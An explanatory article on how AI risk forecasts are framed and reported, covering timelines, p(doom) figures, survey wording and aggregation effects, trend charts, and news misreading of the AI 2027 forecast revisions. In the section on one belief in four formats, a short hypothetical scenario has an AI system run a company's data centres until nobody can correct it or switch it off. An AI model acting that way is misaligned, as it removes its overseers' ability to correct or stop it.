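# How AI Risk Is Communicated: Timelines, Probabilities, Scenarios and Trend Charts

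## Four ways to state a view about AI risk

Researchers, company heads, campaigners and sceptics publish views on how dangerous advanced AI may become, how soon, and why, mostly in one of four formats. A *timeline* is a forecast of when an AI system will first reach a stated capability. A *probability of catastrophe*, or p(doom), is someone's estimate of the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's long-term prospects. A *scenario* is a connected account of how events might unfold, which its writers may offer as a forecast, as one possibility among several, or as a plan. A *capability chart* plots some measure of what AI systems can do against their release dates, usually with a trend line.

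If a person publishes the same beliefs in all four formats, each format will give readers a quite different idea of what that person thinks.

### Who uses each format

Timelines come mostly from specialist forecasters and from surveys of AI researchers. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, brought its dates forward. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that an AI able to take over AI research from people will likely arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development by much. Most of the group's readers already follow the subject, but the post also seeks a change in policy, urging a pause or much slower development. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers, whose combined forecast gave a 10% chance that machines could do every human occupation by 2037 and a 50% chance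 by 2116.

Probabilities of catastrophe tend to come from well-known people, often in interviews, and reach a general audience. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists estimates from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (10% to 25%), Elon Musk (around 20%), the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton (10% to 20%) and the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy (99.99%). Hinton told CNN that anyone who gives such a figure is going on gut feeling.

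*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the usual example of a scenario. It narrates the arrival of superhuman AI period by period, with two alternative endings. Alexander, a blogger, rewrote the text to engage readers.

AI researchers and investors watch METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* more closely than any other chart. METR, a small nonprofit that tests AI models, plots each model's time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a human expert takes to do tasks that METR predicts the model will complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%.

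Open letters and one-sentence statements express alarm without giving readers a date, probability, scenario or trend to examine. Axios reported, for example, that the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon wrote on X that "No other human activity poses this level of danger". Readers learned that an insider was alarmed, but they had to judge the claim by who made it.

### Probabilities, dates and tails

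Musk's 20% is a *subjective probability*, a measure of how strongly he expects something. It is not a frequency, since there are no past cases of civilisations building advanced AI to count. When a forecaster gives many such figures, outsiders can check whether about a fifth of the events called 20% likely happen, but they cannot check a forecast of a single catastrophe this way.

Part of the difficulty is that most of the uncertainty about AI risk is ignorance. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief for policymakers, illustrates this with a six-sided die of which an observer has seen only three faces, one with a star and two blank. A fair estimate of how likely a star is would be 1/3, because one of the three visible faces has one. The evidence firmly supports a star only to the degree of 1/6, because only one of the six faces is known to have one. The plausibility of a star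 is 4/6, because all three hidden faces might also have stars. An expert who gives one number for AI catastrophe may mean any of these.

A *conditional probability* is the chance of one thing given that another happens. If only AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at nearly all cognitive tasks) could cause the catastrophe, then:

P(catastrophe) = P(AGI arrives) × P(catastrophe, if AGI arrives)

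Someone who quotes the last term and someone who quotes the product are answering different questions, and both may call the answer p(doom).

A careful forecaster predicts when an event will happen by spreading 100% of their belief over the possible years and "never". This spread is called a *distribution*, and people summarise it in two main ways. The *modal year* is the most likely year. The *median date* is the date by which the forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that the event will have happened. An average date is little use, because "never" has no date to include.

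A forecast's modal year and its median can be years apart. When *AI 2027* was published in April 2025, its modal year was 2027. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives Daniel Kokotajlo's median for AGI at that time as 2028 and Eli Lifland's as 2031.

The gap arises because these distributions have a *long tail*. AGI cannot arrive before today, so they are cut off on the early side but can extend for decades on the late side. In a reply to a reader on its blog, the AI Futures Project also attributed the gap to slower growth in computing power and the research workforce in later years, which spreads the remaining probability over more years.

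Percentiles let a forecaster show some of this shape. In January 2026, the researcher Ajeya Cotra forecast the longest time horizon any model would reach by the end of the year. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a median of 24 hours, a 20th percentile of about 15 and an 80th of about 40. The 80th percentile is about 16 hours above the median and the 20th about 9 below it, but as ratios the two gaps are almost equal, as they tend to be in forecasts of a quantity that keeps doubling. By early March, after METR estimated a new model's time horizon at about 12 hours, Cotra already thought the forecast was much too conservative.

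### What is supposed to arrive

A forecast date is hard to interpret unless the forecaster says which event it refers to, since two people who both say "three years" may be predicting very different things. *Quickly, There's No Time*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), lists six things people mean when they talk about timelines: the time until a system has particular capabilities, until AI has some effect on the physical world, until AI has taken over AI research, until human decisions can no longer change the outcome, until AIs are visibly in charge, and until everyone is dead.

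The meaning of "doom" varies too. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, 2026) uses P(doom) to mean the probability that AI destroys humanity, but Axios notes that some people also include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society.

A few capability milestones come up repeatedly. High-level machine intelligence is a survey term. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) surveyed 352 researchers about it. The AI Futures Project coined or adopted most of the others. The definition of Automated Coder below follows Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and the definition of superintelligence follows the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025).

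| Milestone | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | The leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | A company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than have the world's best human researchers and no AI |
| Artificial general intelligence (AGI) | AI matches people at nearly all cognitive tasks; sources draw the line in different places |
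| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI is at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks; the AI Futures Project uses this as its version of AGI |
| High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers |
| Superintelligence (ASI) | AI is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks |

Small differences in definition can change a forecast date substantially. The researchers who answered the 2017 survey expected the full automation of labour much later than HLMI, giving it a 50% chance only after 122 years, although the two milestones sound nearly alike.

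### One belief in four formats

A hypothetical forecaster thinks that if AGI arrives, there is a 20% chance it causes an existential catastrophe, regardless of the year. The forecaster holds the following view about when AGI will arrive.

| Period | Chance that AGI arrives then | Chance that it has arrived by the end |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 8% | 8% |
| Year 2 | 20% | 28% |
| Year 3 | 17% | 45% |
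| Year 4 | 13% | 58% |
| Later | 32% | 90% |
| Never | 10% | – |

**As a timeline.** The forecaster can truthfully give three different dates. Year 2 is the most likely year. The median falls in year 4, when the cumulative probability passes 50%. If AGI arrives at all, there are even odds that it does so by the end of year 3, because 45% is half of 90%. The mode is a particularly fragile summary, because there is an 80% chance that AGI does not arrive in that year, and grouping the years in pairs makes years 3 and 4 (30%) more likely than years 1 and 2 (28%). Any single date omits the 32% chance that AGI arrives after year 4, the 10% chance that it never arrives, and whether its arrival would be dangerous. Someone who hears "year 2" in January and "year 4" in June could easily conclude that the forecaster had changed their mind.

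**As a probability of catastrophe.** Multiplying the 90% chance that AGI ever arrives by the 20% chance that it leads to catastrophe if it does gives a p(doom) of 18%. This figure omits both the date and the two probabilities behind it. A second forecaster who gives AGI only a 20% chance of ever arriving, but a 90% chance of ending in catastrophe if it does, also reports 18%. The first forecaster has reason to work on making AGI safer, and the second has reason to make sure that nobody builds it. The first forecaster's chance that AGI arrives within four years and leads to catastrophe is lower, at 58% × 20%, or about 12%.

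**As a scenario.** The forecaster might write: "In the spring of year 2 a company's research system begins to design its own successors, and by autumn the newest of them matches people at nearly all cognitive work. To stay ahead of a rival the company lets it run the data centres, and within months nobody can correct it or switch it off." This is the only version that explains how a catastrophe would happen, so it is the only one that lets a reader argue with the forecaster's reasons. But the forecaster gives only a 4% chance (20% × 20%) that AGI arrives in year 2 and leads to catastrophe, and the spring start, the rival and the data centres each make this exact story less likely. The scenario also leaves out the forecaster's 72% chance that AGI arrives without a catastrophe.

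**As a chart.** The forecaster publishes evidence and leaves readers to infer the belief. Suppose the best model two years ago had a time horizon of one hour, and that the figure has doubled every six months since, to 16 hours today. On a logarithmic scale, where each step up the axis multiplies the value, the points form a straight line, which means exponential growth, as Lee (2026) points out about METR's chart in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. If the forecaster extends the line with dashes, it reaches 160 hours, about a working month, after some 20 months, in year 2. A reader who equates month-long tasks with AGI will take year 2 as the prediction.

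The forecaster gives 72% to AGI coming after year 2 or never, because the trend may bend and because an AI that can do month-long software tasks may not be AGI. The chart shows neither reason. Real forecasters share the second doubt. Lifland and colleagues write that it is unclear what time horizon would correspond even to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one would. The chart also doesn't show how dangerous AGI would be, so someone who expects AGI to go splendidly could draw the same line. One advantage of the chart over the other three formats is that other people can rerun the tests and check the points. This seems to be getting harder in practice. The full title of a METR update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, adds that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

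### Kinds of effect

Whether a format "works" depends on the effect in question, and researchers measure at least five:

- comprehension: whether readers can say what the forecaster believes, including how unsure the forecaster is
- concern: how worried readers are afterwards
- support for policy: whether they favour a particular measure, such as a pause in training the largest models
- experts' own forecasts: whether specialists change their dates or probabilities
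- the agenda: what journalists write about and what officials discuss

These effects often occur without one another. A reader can misunderstand a median completely and be more frightened as a result. Another can follow every step of a scenario, find it gripping, and still think it very unlikely. Journalists can put a forecast on the agenda by ridiculing it.

Circulation is easier to observe than any of the five, and people often treat it as a stand-in for persuasion. The Indian Express' profile of METR, *How do you measure an AI boom?*, calls the METR chart an obsession among AI researchers and Wall Street investors, but adds that some of them study it to confirm what they already believed. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* treats the chart's spread as a worrying sign of how easily even experts accept flawed research when it fits an accepted story. Witkin is right that popularity is no evidence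 of soundness, but his case against the chart's methods needs separate treatment.

A scenario's popularity is poor evidence that it changed minds, because readers choose what they read. Suppose 60% of a scenario's readers were already worried about AI, compared with 40% of people who never opened it. A poll taken afterwards would find a gap of 20 percentage points between the two groups even if the scenario had not changed anyone's mind. Counts of views and shares also include people who shared it to mock it. Opinion may also shift because a striking new model came out in the same month. A *survey experiment* avoids these problems by showing different messages to randomly assigned groups and comparing their answers, so that the groups differ, on average, only in what they saw.

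A document can also change a few people's minds a great deal without reaching a mass audience. Shortly before the AI Futures Project's November update, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate. Lifland and colleagues name that report as the biggest reason for their new forecast, and Lifland's own median for a Superhuman AI Researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027. This is unusually direct evidence of an effect on experts, since they say themselves what changed their minds. thezvi was less impressed, arguing that the AI companies had been describing their internal pace for months and that forecasters should have done much of their updating then. If so, the report's contents mattered less than the fact that it came from METR.

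## How question wording changes the dates and probabilities people give

In the newest wave of the longest-running survey of AI researchers, the 50% dates for two milestones that sound alike were 56 years apart. The date was 2042 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which covers every task, and 2098 for the *full automation of labor*, which covers every occupation. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the results, notes that the researchers who ran the survey are unsure why the gap is so large.

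AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run its Expert Survey on Progress in AI four times since 2016. It collected the latest answers in December 2024 and released them in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, so the answers predate almost two years of rapid progress. Most of the evidence on wording comes from the previous survey, conducted in October 2023, which Grace and colleagues published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in October 2025.

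### From a question to a published date

*Elicitation* is the procedure and wording a researcher uses to get a forecast from someone. The researcher has to choose a milestone, decide whether to ask for a year or a probability, combine the answers, and pick a number to publish. Any of these choices can move the result by decades.

The HLMI and full-automation questions are both about what is feasible, regardless of what employers adopt. The 2016 survey had already shown a gap between the dates people gave for the two, and in 2022 and 2023 it was still more than sixty years. The dates should be closer, because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, and machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation.

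The two questions were introduced differently. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents forecast when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then had to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. That exercise may have made them think of a job that is especially hard to automate, which the words "every task" would not. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap, but they regard it as a framing effect to the extent that the questions describe the same event.

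AI Impacts also varied what it asked people to estimate. Half the respondents received probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and estimated the number of years for each. The other half received numbers of years and estimated the probabilities. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reanalyses the 2023 data and lists the median raw answers.

| Question | Every task (HLMI) | Every occupation |
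|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years | 50% | not asked |
| Chance within 50 years | not asked | 10% |

AI Impacts randomly assigned people to one of two versions of a question about HLMI, so the two groups should not have differed much in what they believed. The median respondent answered 20 years when asked when HLMI would have a 50% chance. In the group asked how likely HLMI was within a given number of years, the median answer was 30% for 20 years and reached 50% only at 40 years. One possible reason is that the numbers in a question act as hints. A person who reads "10, 20, 40 years" may take that as the sensible range and spread their probability across it, while a person who reads "50%" has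 to commit to a year.

### Combining the answers

To merge the two versions, Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution to each person's three answers, then averaged the fitted curves by taking the mean probability for each year. A gamma distribution has two adjustable parameters, so it can pass exactly through only two of the three points. Adamczewski found that one respondent had given an event a 90% chance of happening within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave it 99.98%. Such misfits barely changed the overall result.

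The choice between a mean and a median matters far more. Suppose five experts put the chance of full automation by 2060 at 1%, 1%, 2%, 40% and 90%. The mean is about 27% and the median is 2%. The real answers on occupations followed roughly this pattern for the earlier years, with a large majority near zero and a minority much higher. Averaging years instead of probabilities doesn't work at all, because people can enter any number, however large. The mean answer for how long it will take full automation to reach a 50% chance was about 784,000 years.

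Another way to average forecasts is to convert the probabilities to odds and take the geometric mean (for two forecasters, the square root of the two odds multiplied together). If one forecaster gives 10% and another gives 1%, the ordinary mean is 5.5%, while the geometric mean of the odds, converted back to a probability, is 3.2%. If the second forecaster gives 0.1% instead, the ordinary mean falls only to about 5.1%, but the geometric method gives 1.0%. This method gives extreme answers more influence, which is only wise if the people giving them have good reason to be so sure. It also breaks down on the survey data, where many fitted curves are practically at 0 or 1.

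Adamczewski settled on the median and pooled the task and occupation questions. The effect on the headline dates is large.

| Analysis of the 2023 answers | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks only, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Occupations only, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both pooled, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(The occupation date of 2110 comes from this reanalysis. Grace and colleagues published 2116.)

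Using the same data, one competent analyst could report that researchers expect human-level AI in 2047, and another that they expect it in 2073. Adamczewski has "very low" confidence that the median is better than the mean. Pooling the two questions' answers is debatable too, since it produces a date that neither group of respondents gave. Its main advantage is that it stops people from picking the question whose answer they like. Adamczewski found evidence that the task date had circulated far more widely than the occupation date, even though Grace and colleagues gave them equal prominence.

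Adamczewski suggests publishing two points, 20% by 2048 and 80% by 2103, instead of a 50% year, along with some indication of how much the experts disagree. The middle half of the experts gave automation by 2048 anywhere from a 1% to a 60% chance, a spread that is hard to guess from the single date "2047".

### The extinction questions

The survey's most quoted figure is the median probability respondents give that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. On the general version of the question, the median was 5% in 2023 and 10% in the newest wave.

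Each 2023 respondent got one of three wordings, and almost all also answered a separate question about the long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI).

| Wording in 2023 | Median | Share answering 10% or more |
|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 10% | 51% |
| AI advances cause it within 100 years | 5% | 41% |
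| HLMI, assuming it exists, turns out "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 5% | 38% |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so the probability of extinction from loss of control should be no higher than the probability of extinction from AI overall. The median answer was twice as high. Different people answered each version, so no individual contradicted themselves, but the group's answers were inconsistent. Naming a cause may have made the outcome easier to picture.

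The contradiction is smaller than the medians suggest, though. Most people answer such questions in round numbers, and few choose anything between 5% and 10%, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% once slightly more than half of respondents answer 10% or higher. If the share giving those answers rises from 47% to 51%, the median doubles.

The apparent doubling between 2023 and 2024 is largely of this kind. Portfolio reports that 51% of the newest respondents answered 10% or more across the three extinction wordings combined. Pooling the three 2023 groups gives about 47%. The mean on the general question rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. Researchers' worry has probably increased somewhat, but it has not come close to doubling.

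The mean has its own weakness, because the most pessimistic respondents pull it up. In the newest wave, 26% of respondents gave at least a 25% chance. The 18% mean and the 10% median are both accurate summaries, so people can quote whichever one is as frightening or as calm as they want. Some reporters confuse the two. IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* presented the 5% median as the mean, which was about three times higher. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes news coverage that shortened the event to AI wiping out humanity and left out disempowerment.

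Portfolio cites a separate survey that asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about their main concern, and only 3% named existential risk. That is compatible with a median estimate of 10% for extinction, because a person can think a disaster fairly likely when asked about it directly and still worry mostly about other things. But the 10% figure doesn't show that researchers are preoccupied with extinction.

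### Who answers

For the newest survey wave, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading AI venues. It received 2,052 responses (10%, compared with 15% in 2023) and kept 1,580 after removing those from people it had invited by mistake.

With response rates this low, the people who did not answer could matter more than those who did. Suppose one in ten invited researchers responds, and half of the respondents give extinction at least a 10% chance, but only 30% of the non-respondents would. Then the true share among everyone invited is 32%. A reader commenting on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), a forum summary of the 2023 results, suggested that researchers who do not worry about AI may not have opened the survey.

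AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which Grace wrote in October 2025, replies that the invitations concealed the topic and that AI Impacts paid people to take part. It also reports that most demographic groups responded at similar rates. The *FAQ* adds that only about 10% of respondents had thought extensively about the social effects of smarter-than-human AI, so activists did not dominate the sample. And since 95% of those who began the survey finished it, counting the dropouts could not have brought the median below 5%, even if they had all been the least worried people.

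The strongest of these arguments is that the survey concealed its topic, because people cannot avoid a subject they do not know about, though this may weaken as the survey becomes famous. The dropout calculation covers only people who started the survey, and demographics are a poor guide to opinions. Another bias probably shifts the dates in the opposite direction. AI Impacts thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are under-represented, since those companies now publish less at the venues from which it draws its list. The mix of respondents also affects the results. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, respondents with a first degree from Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those with one from North America.

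Self-selected samples can be much further off. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how an audience at Harvard answered an adapted version of the general extinction question. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40–60% band, compared with 5% among the researchers surveyed in 2023. People who attend an event on AI risk are presumably more worried than most. But the organisers also added the word "unimpeded" to the question and offered ranges instead of a blank box, and more than two years of AI progress separated the two surveys, so it is impossible to tell how much of the gap comes from the audience.

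### Making "AGI" checkable

Forecasting platforms score their users, unlike the AI Impacts survey, so they need *resolution criteria*, rules that settle whether an event has happened. Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter forecasts, defines AGI by a list of tests. As originally written, its best-known AGI question required a single system to pass a two-hour Turing test with adversarial judges, assemble a model car from instructions, and score highly on a broad exam and a set of programming problems.

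A system might meet all of these criteria and still be unable to run a project for a month or learn a new job. The criteria can also be too strict, because they would exclude an AI that outperformed every living scientist but couldn't assemble the model car.

Grace and colleagues report that the Metaculus median fell from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) places the central estimates of prediction markets in the 2030s as of early this year. These dates are earlier than the researchers' 2042, but the researchers were forecasting a far more demanding event. The Metaculus median of 2031 is not a forecast of when machines will do every human job.

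Another way to make AGI checkable is to name a judge. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting, ran a tournament on existential risks. One of its questions was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI existed. According to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, the tournament's superforecasters, people with an excellent record in earlier forecasting contests, gave this a 1% chance by 2030. That figure depends on Bostrom as well as on AI, because even if AGI existed he might be too cautious to affirm it, or too unwell or unwilling to answer.

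A loose definition of AGI can lead some researchers to say it already exists. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers and defined AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its training. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% thought such a system already existed and another 24.3% expected it within two years. Doing a wide range of tasks is a much easier standard to meet than doing every task, but the definition is not the only difference from AI Impacts' survey. The Cybernews sample was small and answered almost two years later.

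### Experts, superforecasters and the public

The same tournament asked for the probability that AI would drive humanity extinct by 2100. According to a summary by Grace and colleagues, the median superforecaster gave 0.38% and the median AI expert 3%. Specialists in existential risk more broadly gave 4.75%.

Here everyone answered about the same event and deadline, so wording cannot explain the eightfold gap between superforecasters and AI experts. The experts knew more about the technology, while the superforecasters had more practice at forecasting and perhaps a stronger habit of expecting the world to go on as before. People who already fear AI may also be more likely to become experts in it. The expert figure is imprecise in any case, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.49% to 10%.

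In a different experiment, the institute varied the wording of the question but not the type of respondent. It asked college graduates to estimate existential risks from AI, and one version of the question gave the odds of some rare events as examples. Estimates in that version were lower by a factor of nearly a million, roughly the gap between 5% and 1 in 20 million.

The lower answer is not necessarily the more honest one, because either question format could sway someone with no firm view. Percentages push people upwards because "1%" feels like a very small number and few people think of typing "0.001%". A list of rare events pushes them down because it suggests that the right answer is similar to the examples. Grace and colleagues concede that their respondents might be open to the same effect, though they expect training in AI and mathematics to offer some protection. They also point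 out that researchers who had thought more about AI risk gave higher probabilities of extremely bad outcomes, although one might expect practice with small probabilities to lower their answers. This is weak reassurance, since worried people have more reason to think about the subject.

The institute now runs a standing panel of experts who make specific forecasts about AI, so that it can measure their accuracy over time. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, attribute about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts to disagreement between experts and about half to each expert's own uncertainty. A reader who knew which expert to trust would therefore still face much of the uncertainty. Portfolio adds that the public expected less progress than the experts on 71% of the panel's forecasts.

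Checkable questions are useful because they can expose poor forecasts. The panel's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, as Live Science reported. This doesn't make the 60% forecast wrong, but people who gave 60% by 2040 are unlikely to have expected a solution within a year. The 2023 AI Impacts respondents did worse, because they expected AI to write a bestselling novel twenty years before it could produce a publishable theorem or solve a long-standing mathematical problem.

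### Whether any wording recovers a belief

Most respondents probably have no number in mind before they are asked, so even a well-worded question cannot draw one out. Only 7.6% of the 2023 respondents said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive. The rest presumably worked out an answer on the spot, using whatever the question gave them.

AI Impacts could test this more directly. To avoid confusing people, it gives each respondent only the fixed-year or only the fixed-probability version. This shows that the two versions produce different answers, but not how a person would respond to noticing the conflict. If respondents saw that they had given HLMI both a 30% and a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years, some would revise one answer and some the other. The revised answers would better reflect what they believe than either of the originals.

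Forecasts that depend on a question's wording can still show how expectations change, as long as the wording stays the same. If the wording adds ten years to everyone's forecast in every survey wave, the difference between waves is unaffected. From 2022 to 2023, the HLMI date moved 13 years earlier and the full-automation date 48 years earlier. In 2024 they moved earlier again, by 5 and 18 years. Even the 2023 framing that produced later dates put HLMI 34 years away, compared with 37 years in the combined 2022 forecast. This is decent evidence that researchers' expectations shifted, even if one doubts the 2042 date itself. Between 2016 and 2022, however, the full-automation date moved 28 years later while the HLMI date hardly moved.

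AI Impacts argues that a median of at least 5% for the probability of extinction is robust because it held across four versions of the question. But all four asked for an ordinary percentage, and none supplied the odds of rare events, the change that made the public's estimates fall sharply. Agreement among the four versions is therefore weaker evidence of robustness than it appears.

Answers can also fall in a narrow range without reflecting knowledge of the risk. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) posed AI Impacts' extinction question to 241 language models. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a much narrower range than the surveyed researchers gave. The most likely reason is that the models' training data included the polls.

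## What journalists and the public make of a forecast date

When the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* in April 2025, its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, thought 2027 was the most likely year for AGI, and his median estimate was 2028. Nine months later, several news outlets reported that he had pushed back his date for the destruction of humanity. He had moved his dates back, but by much less than the articles implied, and he had never been confident of the original ones.

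### How a revision became a postponement

In November 2025 Kokotajlo wrote on X that events were going somewhat slower than in the scenario, and that the date was now "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though". At the end of December the AI Futures Project released a new forecasting model, with a website where visitors could change the assumptions and see how the dates changed. The Guardian, The Independent, the Daily Mirror, the Washington Post and the business magazine Inc. covered the change.

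The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’, expert warns* correctly described 2027 as the most likely year in the original forecast. It then compared that year with the new model's dates, the 2030s for autonomous coding and 2034 for superintelligence, and reported a delay of about three years. But 2034 is seven years after 2027. A three-year delay matches Kokotajlo's separate estimate of "around 2030", so the article seems to have merged two forecasts.

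Inc. went much further in *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026), which opens with the claim that Kokotajlo predicted the end of the world for April 2027. The scenario contains no such prediction. As The Independent explained, AI wipes out humanity around 2030, and only in one of the possible outcomes.

In January 2026 the AI Futures Project published a correction that sorted news outlets' mistakes into three kinds and named the outlets that had made each kind.

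| Outlet | Implied that the authors were confident of 2027 | Compared the old modal year with a different statistic | Presented Lifland's settings as Kokotajlo's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Guardian | yes | yes | yes |
| Daily Mirror | yes | yes | yes |
| The Independent | – | yes | yes |
| Washington Post | – | yes | yes |
| Inc. | yes | – | – |

(The table may be kind to Inc., which also gave 2034 as Kokotajlo's own forecast for superintelligence.)

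Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI was 2028 and Eli Lifland's was 2031, so both gave it less than an even chance of arriving by the end of 2027.

Comparing an old mode with a new median makes a forecast appear to have moved later even when nobody has changed their mind. When the scenario was published, Lifland's median was already four years later than the year in its title.

The new figure in most of the articles was the date displayed on the website, which is what the model produces when every assumption is set to its median value. This can differ from the median date. Suppose AGI requires two breakthroughs, and each independently has an even chance of arriving within five years. A model that uses the median for both will give five years. But the chance that both have arrived by then is 25%, so the real median is later.

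The website's default settings were also Lifland's. A note at the top left of the page explained this, but four of the outlets presented the results as Kokotajlo's. The two forecasters' medians for AGI were about four years apart at the time, so this mix-up could account for much of the apparent delay. The group has since made Kokotajlo's settings the default.

The AI Futures Project accepted part of the blame because it had not presented its old medians or its new mode very prominently. It wrote to the contact address of each publication. According to the group, only one replied, and it denied that anything was wrong. By then other sites were retelling the story. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) described the most likely year as a central estimate, which many readers would take to mean the median.

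One reader of the correction recommended a fixed vocabulary for probabilities, like the one intelligence analysts use. That might help people who read "most likely year" as "likely", but it would not have helped a journalist work out which of three statistics was on the screen or whose statistic it was.

### How far the dates moved

The AI Futures Project also published a history of both forecasters' median dates for AGI. The last row below applies the shift of about a year and a half that the group announced in April 2026.

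| When they gave the forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | – |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | – |
| November 2020 | 2030 | – |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2029, then 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| December 2024 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 (*AI 2027* published) | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
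| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

Between the scenario's publication and the January 2026 correction, Kokotajlo's median moved later by about two and a half years and Lifland's by about three and a half. Neither shift is close to the seven years between 2027 and 2034.

Still, Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI slipped by two and a half years in nine months, which is a large change. The median was a little over three years away in April 2025 and almost five years away in January 2026. The journalists were right that the forecast had slipped, but wrong about how far and about how firm it had been in the first place.

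Three months later, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reversed direction and moved the dates earlier. It begins, "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. METR had revised its time-horizon measurements, and new models such as Claude Opus 4.6 had kept to the fast trend seen since 2024. Both forecasters had assumed that the time horizon doubled every 5.5 months, but Kokotajlo now assumed 4 months and Lifland 4.5. Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one.

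After this revision, Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI was again a little over three years away, about as far off as when *AI 2027* came out.

The trend in such a history depends on where it starts. Kokotajlo's date moved later between April 2025 and January 2026, but a history that starts in 2018 shows it first moving more than forty years earlier and then fluctuating. The early entries are rough, though. The 2070 figure is Lifland's guess at what Kokotajlo's 30% chance by 2040 implied. Some later entries refer to a "point of no return" or to the automation of remote jobs, so even this list does not always track the same event.

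### The year in the title

Critics can fairly answer that anyone who puts a year in a title should expect readers to take it as the prediction. The date was hedged from the first day, when the blog post announcing the scenario, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, carried the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". Kokotajlo also told an interviewer that 2028 was now the better guess. But everyone who named the scenario had to repeat "2027", and people who repeat a title rarely repeat its subtitle.

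Boys Who Cried AI, an anonymous website that collects dated AI predictions, reduces the whole AI 2027 scenario to a prediction of superintelligence, made in 2025, with 2027 as its "predicted arrival". The entry, *Daniel Kokotajlo et al. (AI 2027)*, has no field for a probability.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued when the AI 2027 scenario came out that it was fiction and had only a very small chance of unfolding as described. Politicians and podcasters took it seriously anyway. In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, Marcus complains that the United States then built its AI policy and much of its economy around a fantasy. He also reports that Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, reacted angrily to Kokotajlo's new date, as though someone had misled him.

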